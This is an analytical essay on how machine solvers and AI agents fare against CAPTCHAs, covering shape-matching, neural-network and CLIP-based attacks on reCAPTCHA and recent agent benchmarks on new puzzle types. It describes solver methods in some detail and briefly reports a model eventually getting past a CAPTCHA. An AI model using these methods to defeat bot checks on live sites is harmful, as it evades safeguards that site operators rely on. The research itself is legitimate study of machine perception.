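Even a fair comparison of session pass rates might not compare sight, because a visitor can pass or fail a CAPTCHA for other reasons. On reCAPTCHA, a user signed in to a Google account with a good reputation may get the tick immediately without seeing a picture. A program that borrows such an account would pass in the same way. To prevent this, Sivakorn and Gottlieb ran every session in a new browser with no account and no history. Their program still imitated some features of ordinary human browsing, so the 92.6% reflects that imitation as well as the vision models.

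Background checks can also make the puzzles harder during an experiment. In Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*, the computer scientist Andreas Plesner of ETH Zurich says that many of reCAPTCHA's safeguards concern how visitors solve the puzzle rather than whether they can. After an internet address had solved many puzzles, reCAPTCHA gave it harder ones or blocked it completely. A program's pass rate might therefore fall because the program had done well earlier, which could not happen under the fixed D of the 2003 definitions.

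A pass may come from a person instead of a program, because attackers can forward puzzles to paid workers. Such attacks succeed against the website, but Baecher and colleagues exclude them when they discuss whether a CAPTCHA is broken.

Failures can be just as misleading, because a solver can pick the right squares but run out of time. Baecher and colleagues recommend that every puzzle expire, to limit an attacker's time, and a reCAPTCHA session lasts about two minutes. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 38 seconds on a nine-picture puzzle and 84 seconds on one with 16 squares, and its slowest answer took more than four and a half minutes. When Sivakorn and Gottlieb tried it on live puzzles, it passed consistently if the session consisted of one puzzle whose pictures did not change. Every failure they saw was a time-out in which the model had picked the right squares. The trial was too small for them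 to report a pass rate, but these correct answers would have counted as failures in one.

In an episode revealed in September 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 struggled at length with a CAPTCHA, going over the same images until the challenge expired (Schneier 2026, *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*). It eventually passed by working faster, according to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026).

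Time limits also affected the ranking in Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, a 2025 comparison of three models. Roundtable is developing its own ways to check that a user is human. Each model controlled a web browser and tried to pass reCAPTCHA on Google's demonstration page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. There were 75 trials in all, so if each model had 25, Claude led Gemini by one trial.

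GPT-5's low score is not good evidence that it saw less well than the other two models. According to Roundtable, it reasoned for longer than they did and kept selecting and deselecting the same squares, so its puzzles often expired. The instructions may have made this worse, because they required every model to double-check its answer in a separate step before submitting it.

The company also counted individual puzzles, and on this measure all three models look much weaker. It had told the models to stop after five puzzles, but they often continued, making 388 attempts over the 75 trials. On fixed grids of nine pictures, Gemini was right 56% of the time, Claude 47% and GPT-5 23%. Gemini did better than Claude on these puzzles despite its lower overall pass rate.

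On grids that replace each picture after a click, the scores fell to 13% for Gemini, 21% for Claude and 2% for GPT-5. Roundtable attributes much of this to the software the models used to operate the browser. The models often picked the correct pictures, then treated the new ones as an error and tried to undo their clicks. A person with perfect eyesight who had never used a website might do the same.

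Poor vision is a more plausible explanation for the failures on puzzles with 16 squares. None of the three models got more than 2% of them right, and they had trouble finding the edges of objects that were partly hidden or spread over several squares. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero, whereas the later Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50.5% on the same type of puzzle in Sivakorn and Gottlieb's offline test. The newer model may well see better, but it also had no time limit and did not have to click any buttons. We can't tell from the two experiments how much of the improvement came from better vision and how much from the easier conditions.

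## What the successful solvers had learned

Two programs can get the same score on a CAPTCHA after learning very different things. One may have learned what letters look like in general, while the other learned only how one company's software distorts them. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at each solver's method and training data.

### Finding letters and naming them

Reading distorted text involves segmentation, which is working out where each character is, and recognition, which is deciding which character it is. One of the first successful solvers did both by comparing shapes. Mori and Malik tested it on two puzzles from Carnegie Mellon in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003). EZ-Gimpy, which Yahoo used, showed a single distorted word on a cluttered background. Gimpy, the harder puzzle, showed ten words in overlapping pairs and required any three.

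The program marks points along the edges in an image. For each point, it records roughly how far away the other points are, in which directions, and which way the edges run at those points. Mori and Malik call this record a shape context. It changes little when a letter bends, so the tip of a warped "A" has nearly the same shape context as the tip of a clean one.

The first version of the solver started from 26 clean pictures, one for each letter. It took 30 to 50 points from each puzzle image, compared their shape contexts with those of the clean letters, and guessed which letters might be present and where. It then linked guesses that ran from left to right without a large overlap or gap, since these could be neighbours in a word. Most of the strings were nonsense, so the program kept only those that matched one of the 561 words in EZ-Gimpy's dictionary. Finally, it bent the clean letters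 of each remaining word to fit the image and chose the word that fitted best. It read 158 of 191 test images correctly (83%), which agrees with the probability of roughly 0.8 that von Ahn and colleagues cited.

A second version did better by comparing long stretches of the image with whole dictionary words instead of looking for letters. It got 176 of the same 191 images right, or 92%. Gimpy needed this approach because its overlapping words made single letters almost impossible to read. The program used the first or last two letters to draw up a shortlist from a dictionary of 411 words, then matched the whole words. It solved a third of 24 puzzles. That understates how well it read individual words, since a program that gets 70% of single words right will get three in a row right only about 34% of the time.

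Both versions depended heavily on the dictionary. A person can read a distorted surname they have never seen, but the program could only choose among the words in its dictionary. Mori and Malik also point out that printed words are flat, so the puzzles never tested whether the program could handle changes in viewpoint, shading or lighting. They did not test people on the same images, so it is uncertain whether the program even matched human scores. The 92% score shows that the program could pick out a known word on a cluttered background.

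Other early solvers relied on machine learning. Chellapilla and Simard (2004), in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, found that most of the text CAPTCHAs then in use tested recognition almost exclusively. Once a program had located the characters, which was often trivial, a network could learn to name them. The researchers built a separate recogniser for each of five companies' tests.

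This raised the question of whether people had any advantage in recognition. *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) compared 44 employees of a large software company with a convolutional neural network. Such a network slides small filters across an image to detect simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. During training, an algorithm adjusts the filters until the network's answers match the correct ones. In this study, the network received a picture of one character and chose among 31 letters and digits. The team left out I, O, Q, 0 and 1, which are easy to confuse.

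The team ran seven experiments, each with its own kind of distortion or clutter. For each one, they generated 110,000 characters, trained the network on 90,000, used 10,000 to check its progress and tested it on the remaining 10,000. The employees worked at their own pace and took 19 seconds on average to identify ten characters.

The network matched or outperformed people in all seven experiments. With mild distortion, both made hardly any mistakes. Differences appeared when the distortion went well beyond what a real website would use. In one experiment, small ripples ran along the strokes of each character. People coped up to a setting of 40 but did poorly from 60 upwards, while the network was still over 99.5% accurate at 60 and over 96% at 80. With thin lines drawn across the characters, people's accuracy fell quickly once the lines became dense, while the network's stayed above 95%.

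This is good evidence that the network scored as well as people, and it clearly did better at the harder settings. But it had been trained on 90,000 characters with the same kind of distortion, all in Times Roman at one size, while the participants had no comparable training. The experiment did not test whether the network could read the same letters in another typeface. The strings were also random, so people could not use the cues that real words usually provide.

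Chellapilla and colleagues concluded that CAPTCHA designers could no longer get much protection from making characters hard to recognise. They advised making the characters harder to separate, or segment, because people were still better than machines at that. They add in a footnote that people very likely separate and recognise characters at the same time, so the network had learned one half of a task that people may never split in two.

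Programs soon caught up on segmentation, the other half of the task. For years, according to *The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014), attackers had to write a new segmentation routine by hand for each CAPTCHA's distortions, which limited every solver to the tests its author had studied. The paper's solver separates and recognises the characters in a single step and needs no such routine. This removed much of the human help and made the machine's procedure a little more like the one Chellapilla and colleagues attributed to people.

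### Networks trained on one kind of puzzle

A deep convolutional network can read text without an explicit segmentation step. In 2013 and 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google developed one to read house numbers in Street View photographs. It takes the pixels of the whole image as input and outputs the whole string of characters. Google also trained a network of this kind on reCAPTCHA's text, and in 2014 it announced that the network could solve the most difficult variant with 99.8% accuracy, a figure repeated in *The Surprising Secrets Behind Those CAPTCHA Images*.

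People are unlikely to do better than 99.8% on heavily distorted text. The usual figure for human accuracy on reCAPTCHA's text is 87.4%, from 2017, although it comes from a different set of puzzles. People miss some of these puzzles because the image has more than one reasonable reading, according to *This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs*, a news report on the 2017 research. A network trained on the official answers may learn which reading is marked correct, which would raise its score without improving its vision.

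Text CAPTCHAs also suit this method unusually well, because a program draws each puzzle from a known answer. Anyone who can imitate the program can generate unlimited labelled examples. Mori and Malik did not need to imitate it, because the code for the puzzles they attacked was public.

*Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) describes the strengths and weaknesses of training on synthetic CAPTCHAs. The researchers wrote a generator that could reproduce several styles of CAPTCHA and trained a separate network on each style. The networks were fast and very accurate, but their accuracy fell when real images differed from the generated ones. The researchers made them more robust by improving the generator.

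Photographs are harder to mass-produce with correct labels, so people usually have to label them. The best-known example is a 2024 attack on reCAPTCHA's image puzzles by Andreas Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zurich, which Sivakorn and Gottlieb describe in their survey of earlier solvers. For puzzles made up of separate pictures, Plesner's team further trained an existing image model, YOLOv8, on about 14,000 labelled images in 13 object classes. The model rates each picture separately for how well it fits each class, and the solver selects the pictures whose class matches the instruction. For a single photograph cut into squares, the team used a version of YOLOv8 that outlines objects, without further training. The solver passed nearly every time.

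Thirteen classes can be enough for a solver because reCAPTCHA's puzzles vary little. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's 1,000 puzzles contained only 13 keywords, and a solver that recognized just five of them (bicycles, buses, crosswalks, motorcycles and cars) could attempt more than 76% of the puzzles.

Plesner's solver is strong evidence of score parity on these puzzles, but its design rules out transfer parity for the separate pictures. If Google started asking for wheelbarrows, most people would not notice any important change, whereas the classifier would have no wheelbarrow category. Somebody would have to collect and label pictures of them before it could answer.

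### A model based on the visual cortex

Dileep George and his colleagues at Vicarious tried to avoid this dependence on the training set. They argued that people can read a new style of CAPTCHA without practising on it, so a program that needs millions of examples of one style must be doing something different. Their alternative, the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), borrows several features from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes visual information. Vicarious announced its early results in 2013 and published the method in *Science* as *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (George et al., 2017).

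The RCN treats contours and surfaces separately. A contour is an object's outline, and a surface is whatever fills it, such as a colour or texture. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) connects this separation to the arrangement of the primary visual cortex, where some columns of cells respond mainly to edges at particular angles and others to patches with no particular direction.

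In the contour part of the model, short pieces of edge combine into larger features, and these combine into whole letters. Each piece can shift slightly, so the model can recognise an "A" with a bent leg. If every piece could shift independently, the letter would break up into unconnected strokes, so links between neighbouring pieces make them move together. The surface part assumes that neighbouring patches look alike unless a contour runs between them. An "A" filled with stripes therefore has the same contours as a plain black one.

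The model is also generative, meaning that it can draw new versions of a letter such as "A". To read a puzzle, it searches for the set of letters that best explains the whole image. Edges suggest possible letters, and each suggested letter predicts which other edges should be present. In an example from George and colleagues, a "u" sits next to an "n", and some of the middle strokes look like an "m". The model rejects the "m" because "un" explains more of the image. It assigns each stroke to a letter, so it separates the characters while it recognises them.

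For reCAPTCHA, the model trained on just five clean examples of each character, which *This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs* identifies as letters in the Georgia typeface. The model scored 66.6% on reCAPTCHA. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports lower scores of 64.4% on BotDetect's puzzles, 57.4% on Yahoo's and 57.1% on PayPal's. Vicarious could raise the model's accuracy to as much as 90% by tuning it to a single style.

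The researchers also trained a conventional convolutional network for comparison. It reached 89.9%, but only after training on 2.3 million images, according to *This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs*. In *GOTCHA, CAPTCHA!*, Simanaitis (2017) quotes the *Science* paper's estimate that the conventional network needed a training set 50,000 times larger than the RCN's.

The conventional network looked like the better reader until the researchers moved the letters slightly further apart. Wider spacing should, if anything, make a word easier to read, but the conventional network's accuracy dropped severely while the RCN's held up. Vicarious made the images for this test itself, so the results are not directly comparable with the scores on real reCAPTCHA puzzles.

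### How much like human vision?

George and colleagues base their case on more than the CAPTCHA scores. In the 2020 paper, they explain that they looked for features of the brain that also match some regularity in the world and make a model more efficient. One of their main examples is the split between contours and surfaces. People can recognise a rainbow-coloured banana or a chair made of ice the first time they see one, and children understand line drawings without training, which makes sense if the brain stores an object's shape separately from its appearance. Natural scenes also tend to consist of fairly smooth regions with sharp boundaries, so a system that expects such scenes has less to learn.

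People find QR codes very hard to tell apart or remember, but a convolutional network can learn to classify them, and even patterns of random noise. George and colleagues take this as a sign that such networks lack the built-in expectations of human vision. This kind of argument is good for comparing processes because it is based on what people find difficult as well as what they can do. But it is stronger evidence against convolutional networks as models of human vision than for the RCN, since a model can differ from a convolutional network without resembling a person.

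The small training set is less impressive than it appears, because Vicarious built into the RCN by hand much of what a conventional network has to learn from examples, including the continuity of outlines and the separation of objects from their backgrounds. Vicarious calls this "scaffolding" and argues that evolution gave the human cortex something similar. But a small training set alone does not show that a method is brain-like. Mori and Malik's solver started from only one clean picture of each letter, although it also had the advantage of a dictionary, and they did not present it as a model of the cortex.

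Borrowing from neuroscience does not settle the matter either, because convolutional networks also draw on it. George and colleagues themselves trace these networks' tolerance of small shifts in an image to the work of the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel on how cells in the visual cortex respond. When Vicarious first announced its results in 2013, the AI researcher Yann LeCun told Scientific American that there were already many impressive vision systems inspired by the brain, and that their makers had published results on shared benchmarks. The 2017 paper answered the complaint about publication, but the RCN was still not the only candidate for a brain-like design.

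Another possible explanation for the conventional network's failure on the spacing test is that its training images all had similar spacing, in which case more varied images might have fixed the problem. The work on synthetic data supports this, since training on better generated images made networks more robust. George and colleagues could reply that somebody would first have to anticipate the change, and that people manage without such preparation. That seems right about transfer, but it leaves open whether the conventional network was incapable of reading widely spaced letters or just had not been trained on them.

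The RCN's skill transferred across changes in spacing and across four companies' puzzles better than its rival's did. It did not reach transfer parity, since people were about 20 percentage points more accurate on reCAPTCHA. The evidence for process parity is weaker, because it consists mainly of similarities in design. A direct test would compare the words that the model misread with the words that people misread. In its 2017 article, Vicarious quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that a program able to handle letterforms as flexibly as people do would need full-scale artificial intelligence. The company acknowledged that it was still far from recognising the letter "A" with that flexibility.

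### Matching pictures with phrases

CLIP, the model that Sivakorn and Gottlieb used for puzzles with nine separate pictures, was trained on 400 million pictures paired with text, and not on CAPTCHAs. One part of the model turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and another turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Each list can be treated as an arrow. Training adjusts both parts so that a picture's arrow points in nearly the same direction as the arrow for its own text, and away from the arrows for other texts.

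The usual measure of agreement between a picture's list *p* and a text's list *t* is their cosine similarity:

sim(*p*, *t*) = (*p* · *t*) / (|*p*| |*t*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The answer is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the puzzle asks for cars. The solver compares each picture with two phrases, "a photo of cars" and "a photo of something else", and subtracts the second similarity from the first. In Sivakorn and Gottlieb's example, one picture shows a car on a road. Its similarity to the first phrase is 0.32 and its similarity to the second is 0.28, so its score is

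0.32 − 0.28 = 0.04

The solver selects any picture that scores at least 0.02, so it selects this one. Another picture in the same puzzle shows only road. It also matches "cars" slightly better than "something else", perhaps because roads and cars often appear together, but the difference is less than 0.02, so the solver rejects it.

These margins are small. Scores usually fall between −0.10 and 0.10, so moving the threshold by as little as 0.01 can change which pictures the solver selects. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used their hand-labelled puzzles to set the threshold and to choose the best of three sizes of CLIP. They did not train the model on these puzzles, but both choices relied on examples of the task, so the solver's score of 58% may be slightly too high.

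In another way, 58% understates the model's ability, because one mistake among nine pictures spoils the whole answer. If mistakes were independent, a solver would need to judge about 94% of single pictures correctly to complete 58% of the puzzles, since 0.94⁹ is about 0.57. The same calculation suggests that Claude Sonnet 5, which completed 95.5% of the nine-picture puzzles it tried, judged about 99.5% of single pictures correctly. Claude was more accurate than CLIP in Sivakorn and Gottlieb's own results, although they suggest that larger vision-language models have no advantage over CLIP on this task. CLIP's advantage is that it is free and runs on an ordinary laptop.

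When a photograph is cut into 16 squares, the solver must locate an object as well as identify it. For this task, Sivakorn and Gottlieb used OWLv2, which compares a phrase with regions of the photograph and draws a box around each match. It too accepts any phrase, so neither model is limited to a fixed list of objects.

If Google did switch to wheelbarrows, a person using this solver would only have to put a new word into the phrase. CLIP might still do badly on wheelbarrows, but it could produce an answer. It can therefore transfer from one object to another within the same kind of puzzle, which Plesner's classifier cannot do, even though Plesner's solver scored much better on reCAPTCHA. The objects were probably in CLIP's training data, because 400 million pictures from many sources must include a great many buses and bicycles. People have seen plenty of buses too, so this is not an unfair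 advantage. However, CLIP probably does not have process parity with people, since they do not learn to recognise a bus from hundreds of millions of captions.

### Did AI win when CAPTCHAs lost?

The first major defeat of a CAPTCHA seemed to bear out the win-win prediction. *Up to the Challenge*, a 2002 article in SIAM News, reports that Manuel Blum was delighted by Mori and Malik's success, particularly because they had used a very general technique. Udi Manber of Yahoo, a former computer science professor, thought the result was nice academically but could see more work ahead for Yahoo.

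The technique was general. On the project's web page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, Mori and Malik explain that the same basic ideas had helped to find people in images, match handwritten digits and recognise three-dimensional objects. Malik and two colleagues had already introduced shape contexts in 2000. Mori and Malik extended the method to solve the CAPTCHA, which was a demanding test of it.

It helps to divide each solver into the part that its makers prepared for the puzzle and the part that came from elsewhere.

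| Solver | Prepared for the puzzle | Brought from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mori and Malik | Dictionary of possible words, rules for linking letters | Shape matching |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Training on reCAPTCHA text | Network design for reading house numbers |
| George and colleagues | Clean letters, optional tuning to one style | General model of contours and surfaces |
| Plesner and colleagues | About 14,000 labelled pictures in 13 classes | YOLOv8 |
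| Sivakorn and Gottlieb | Threshold, choice of model size | CLIP and OWLv2 |

The items in the middle column are of little use except for solving CAPTCHAs. The general abilities are mostly in the last column, and researchers developed most of them for other purposes. CLIP, for example, would be just as capable if nobody had used it on reCAPTCHA.

The prediction therefore holds better for the field as a whole than for individual attacks. The designers of CAPTCHAs bet that reading distorted text and naming objects in photographs were hard problems worth solving. Researchers have largely solved them, and the results are useful far beyond CAPTCHAs. A network that reads house numbers can help put addresses on a map, and a model like CLIP can search a photo collection for almost anything a person can describe. This usefulness is the best reason to treat the defeat of CAPTCHAs as a sign of real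 progress in machine perception. Von Ahn made a similar point about Vicarious in 2013. He told Scientific American that even if its approach proved a dead end, computer vision would at least have applications, such as helping a self-driving car notice a pedestrian.

But a CAPTCHA can also be beaten without much progress in AI. By 2013, von Ahn had received as many as 50 claims from people who said they could beat the test, and it is unlikely that each involved a new advance. George told WGBH (*AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say*, 2017) that previous attempts had exploited weaknesses in one kind of CAPTCHA, which its makers could fix with slight changes. He had an interest in making his own method, the RCN, look different. However, *The End is Nigh*, which was not promoting the RCN, describes the same dependence on routines written for particular tests.

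The 2003 proof allows for such narrow successes, because a program can pass a test that covers only 13 kinds of object by recognizing only those 13. CLIP's 58% is therefore better evidence of progress in machine vision than the nearly perfect score of Plesner's classifier.

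## Whether the skill carries over to new kinds of CAPTCHA

CLIP can recognize wheelbarrows as readily as buses, but in both cases the task is to pick out pictures of a named object. A website could also change the task, for example by asking visitors to put a dot at the end of a winding road. Most people can do this without practice, and a machine with transfer parity would do it about as well.

The models that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 did not handle new kinds of CAPTCHA as well as people did. They often solved unfamiliar puzzles that depended on recognising objects, but did far worse than people when they had to give an exact position, work through several spatial steps or combine what they saw at different moments. Some of these failures came from the way the models received the images, and at least one of the puzzles did not stay hard for long.

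### Scores on mixed sets of puzzles

The simplest test of transfer is to give one model many kinds of puzzle without training it on any of them. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with 20 kinds inspired by commercial CAPTCHAs. It tested agents, which are programs that let a language model operate software by itself. Each agent received screenshots of a web page and decided where to click, drag or type. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, running on OpenAI's o3, solved 40%, while those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25%.

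These percentages are rough because each agent tried each kind of puzzle only once. The paper's own breakdown lists o3 as solving seven of the 20 kinds, which would be 35%. The breakdown is still more informative than the total. All nine models could pick out a named animal and most could match two pictures, but none could add up the numbers on a set of dice, complete a sliding puzzle or click on icons in a given order.

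*COGNITION* took 378 puzzles of 18 kinds from the same collection, so it isn't independent evidence about other puzzles. Instead of using a browser, each model received an image and an instruction and replied with a short answer, such as a number or a pair of coordinates. The seven set-ups averaged 42.3%, and clearer instructions raised this only to 43.4%. GPT-5 did best, with 60.7%.

Scores differed sharply between kinds of puzzle. Eleven kinds averaged above 40% with either set of instructions, and most of these involved recognition or a simple choice between squares. Six kinds stayed below 20%. They included placing a dot at the end of a path, adding up dice, clicking icons in order and finding the largest area in a drawing.

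Luo and colleagues had to make their own puzzles because researchers can't get commercial ones in bulk. For *CAPTURE*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) instead collected 25 kinds of puzzle from the public pages of 31 providers. People scored between 87% and nearly 100% on every kind. Eleven models, most of them older than those in *COGNITION*, averaged 84% on distorted words but 2% on a match-three game and 1% on jigsaws.

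In that study, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97% on grids of nine pictures, and people scored 94%. The model's skill did not carry over to jigsaws, on which it scored 5% and people scored 88%. Someone who saw only the grid scores might have concluded that the model sees as well as a person.

Better software around a model can help it solve more kinds of puzzle. Xiwen Teoh and colleagues presented a solver called Halligan at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports that it solved 60.7% of puzzles across 26 kinds. Halligan treats each puzzle as a search, in which GPT-4o explores possible actions to reach a stated goal. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o solved only 5.7% of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld*, although those puzzles were different. Halligan is therefore good evidence that a general procedure can apply the same vision to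 many tasks. But its success rate fell by 15 to 50 percentage points when the test added distractions such as visual noise or advertising banners. An advert beside a puzzle rarely stops a person from solving it, so Halligan lacked transfer parity even on kinds of puzzle it could handle.

### What practice can and cannot fix

A model may fail a new kind of puzzle simply because the kind is new to it. Researchers can test this by training the model on that kind and checking whether it still fails. In *MCA-Bench*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) did this for 20 kinds of puzzle with a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained a separate add-on to the model for each kind, using more than 180,000 examples in total, or about 9,000 per kind. The table shows how often people and models succeeded within two tries.

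| Puzzle | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no special training | Qwen before training | Qwen after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing squares in a 3×3 grid | 96% | 82% | 66% | 96.5% |
| Reading a distorted word | 88.5% | 92% | 2% | 98.5% |
| Clicking letters in order | 96% | 90.5% | 34% | 92.5% |
| Sliding a block into place | 98% | 23% | 10% | 36.5% |
| Swapping tiles to restore a picture | 98% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |

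Training greatly improved Qwen's reading of distorted words. Its earlier score of 2% cannot have reflected a general limit on machine vision, since Gemini scored 92% without special training. Training barely changed Qwen's results on the tile puzzle, which Gemini also failed almost every time. Lack of familiarity is therefore a good explanation for Qwen's low score on distorted words, but a poor one for the failures on the tile puzzle.

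Wu and colleagues summarise the trained model's scores as ranging from over 96% on simple tasks to 2.5% on complex ones, though it scored slightly below 2.5% on the tile puzzle. Because the model was trained on each puzzle, its high scores are evidence that it can match human scores on those puzzles, but little evidence that its skill transfers to new ones. The low scores may make its vision seem weaker than it is, because the team trained it on images of only 224 by 224 pixels, which could blur the details that show where a block or tile belongs.

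Retrying also helped people far more than it helped the model. People restored 80.5% of the tile pictures on the first attempt and 98% within two. The trained Qwen solved 36% of the sliding puzzles on the first attempt and only 36.5% within five. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 89% within five, so it apparently kept making the same mistake.

### The right idea in the wrong place

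In many of their failures, the models describe a sensible way to solve the puzzle and then give the wrong answer. *COGNITION* asked GPT-5 to explain its choices on the hardest puzzles. One puzzle showed a car's route through a drawing of a city, and the model had to put a dot where the route ended. GPT-5 described following the green path through its turns to the far end, but then chose a point more than 700 pixels from the correct one.

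When GPT-5 had to click on icons in order, it usually got the order right, but its clicks could land 40 to 300 pixels from the icons. On a dice puzzle, its explanation described counting only the top faces and gave a subtotal for each of six panels. The subtotals added up to its answer of 92, but the correct total was 69, so the error must have come from reading the dice. Such explanations are useful clues, but they may not match how a model reached its answer.

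*COGNITION* also changed an easy puzzle to see whether the models could adapt. Instead of picking the square that contained a particular animal, they had to click on every visible eye of the animal, to within 15 pixels. GPT-5's success rate fell from over 95% to zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from over 90% to 23.3%.

Some models clicked on the cheek of an animal in profile, where a second eye would be if the animal faced the camera. This looks like weak sight, because the answer fits what animals usually have rather than what the picture shows. Other clicks landed on the face but missed the eye, possibly because the models had trouble turning a location into coordinates. *COGNITION* argues that the new version would be easy for people but gives no human scores for it. A limit of fifteen pixels might be strict for a person with a small screen, so the fall to zero is weaker evidence against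 the models than it seems.

In other cases, the way the researchers presented the puzzle clearly caused part of the failure. GPT-5 solved 30% of puzzles that asked it to select the squares containing a given object, but none after the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt. In the failures they examined, GPT-5 had confused one of the examples with the question and kept describing the example's picture, a street festival at night. But worked examples raised its score from 0% to 50% on a puzzle about matching an object's rotation.

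In a broader check, *CAPTURE*, Zhang and Zhou separated the written instruction from the picture, gave the models both again and asked them to describe the solution carefully. The average score on sliders rose from 11% to 80%, although a description can be correct without being precise enough to move a slider to the right spot. The same changes raised the score on jigsaws from 1% to just 12% and on the match-three game from 2% to 8%. Clumsy presentation can therefore make a model look much worse than it is, but it does not explain the whole gap.

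### Puzzles designed around the gap

Several teams have used these weaknesses to design new CAPTCHAs. Their results are the most striking evidence against the idea that models carry the skill over to new puzzles as well as humans do, but a model can fail a puzzle for reasons unrelated to how well it sees.

#### Reasoning about space

*Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025) uses seven tasks that draw on people's sense of three-dimensional space. In one, Sun Direction, the solver uses the shadows in a picture to work out where the sun is, then chooses the answer from a list. A program builds a scene from random settings and calculates the correct answer from its geometry. It then makes wrong answers by changing the spatial relations slightly. It rejects the scene if objects intersect or more than one answer could be right, and otherwise draws the picture. People typically solved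 the Sun Direction puzzles in about two seconds.

Ten models tried 1,050 puzzles from the seven tasks. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 31.0% right, while guessing would get 21.4%. People scored 89.5% on a sample of 70 puzzles, but a puzzle counted as passed if at least two people got it right, so a typical person may have done worse. The paper also gives a human score of 99.8% where it compares its test with others.

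The same study also used 150 reCAPTCHA puzzles, so it tests transfer fairly directly. People scored 86.4% on reCAPTCHA and about the same on the spatial puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.3% on reCAPTCHA but 29.0% on the spatial puzzles, even though guessing was far more likely to succeed on the spatial ones.

The models saw still pictures and chose from a list of answers, so missed clicks or video frames do not explain their failures. On tasks about basic spatial relations, o4-mini scored 60%, compared with 17% expected from guessing. On tasks that required several mental transformations, it scored 25.3%, compared with 25% from guessing. It could take in enough of a picture to answer many of the simpler questions but could not reliably manipulate the scene in several steps, so trouble making out the pictures is not the best explanation. This counts against the claim that it sees as well as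 a person only if seeing includes that kind of reasoning.

#### Acting on a live page

Several members of the *Open CaptchaWorld* team later designed puzzles that require the solver to watch, remember and move things on a web page. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes 27 kinds. One is a jigsaw, in which the solver drags pieces of a picture into place and then clicks "Submit". In the failure the paper illustrates, the agent scrolled, examined the right part of the page and clicked "Submit" at its sixth step without dragging anything.

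People solved 98.8% of the puzzles and took 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 3.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 3.0%. GPT-5.2's score on each kind of puzzle is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that it tried five of each. If so, it solved eight of 135 puzzles, only four more than Claude.

The scores are low partly because of how the team chose the puzzles. It kept a kind of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%, so a model similar to Gemini 3 Flash was almost certain to do badly. The 5.9% therefore does not measure how well GPT-5.2 would do on a typical new puzzle that people find easy. Still, GPT-5.2 could not solve many such puzzles, which is enough to rule out transfer parity for that model.

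Much of the difficulty was in operating the page. Claude Opus 4.5 solved none of 135 puzzles with one browser-control program and 4.4% with another. Claude also completed 60% of the ordinary jigsaws, while the other five models completed none, so machine vision can be good enough to solve them. The agents worked from a screenshot at each step, and some of the puzzles depend on movement, which a single screenshot can't show.

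Weak vision is a more plausible explanation for failures at counting holes. None of the models that Liu and colleagues tested solved a single hole-counting puzzle. *COGNITION* also gave models a hole-counting puzzle, using still images and no browser, and all 140 attempts failed. Those models were older and included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but problems with mouse control or screenshot timing could not have caused their failures.

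#### Shapes made of motion

*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a puzzle whose answer is very hard to find in any single frame. In the simplest version, the page plays a three-second loop of moving dots. The dots inside the shapes of four characters drift in one direction, while the dots around them drift in the opposite direction. A person can see the characters while the video plays because their dots move together, but if it stops, the characters more or less disappear into a field of similar dots. The visitor chooses the correct answer from six options. Other versions use the dots to show a rotating object or a person doing an action.

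People got 99.6% right. Ten models controlling a browser through the same program scored between 13.8% and 16.8%, and guessing would give 16.7%. The best result in a browser was 20.8%, from GPT-5.4 using its own built-in method of controlling a computer. The other models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the background dots and left everything else unchanged. GPT-5.4's score on the four-character puzzles rose from 17% to 96.5%. It could clearly read the characters, find the right option and submit it, but it could not separate the characters from the moving background.

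An agent's occasional screenshots might not capture the movement. To test this explanation, the researchers removed the browser and gave the models ten frames from each second of video. Average scores were still only 17.0% to 20.9%, so too few screenshots cannot fully explain the failures.

However, the frame test does not fully separate how well the models see from the effect of the input they received. The original video has 30 frames per second, and a dot moves three times as far between the frames the models received as it does between frames of the original. With so many similar dots, these larger jumps make it harder to tell which dot went where. The human scores come from the full video, and people who had to study 30 separate stills might do badly too.

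The models also had trouble recognising a person's actions from a few moving points. Even without background dots to hide the points, no model scored more than about 33% on these puzzles, while people scored 100%.

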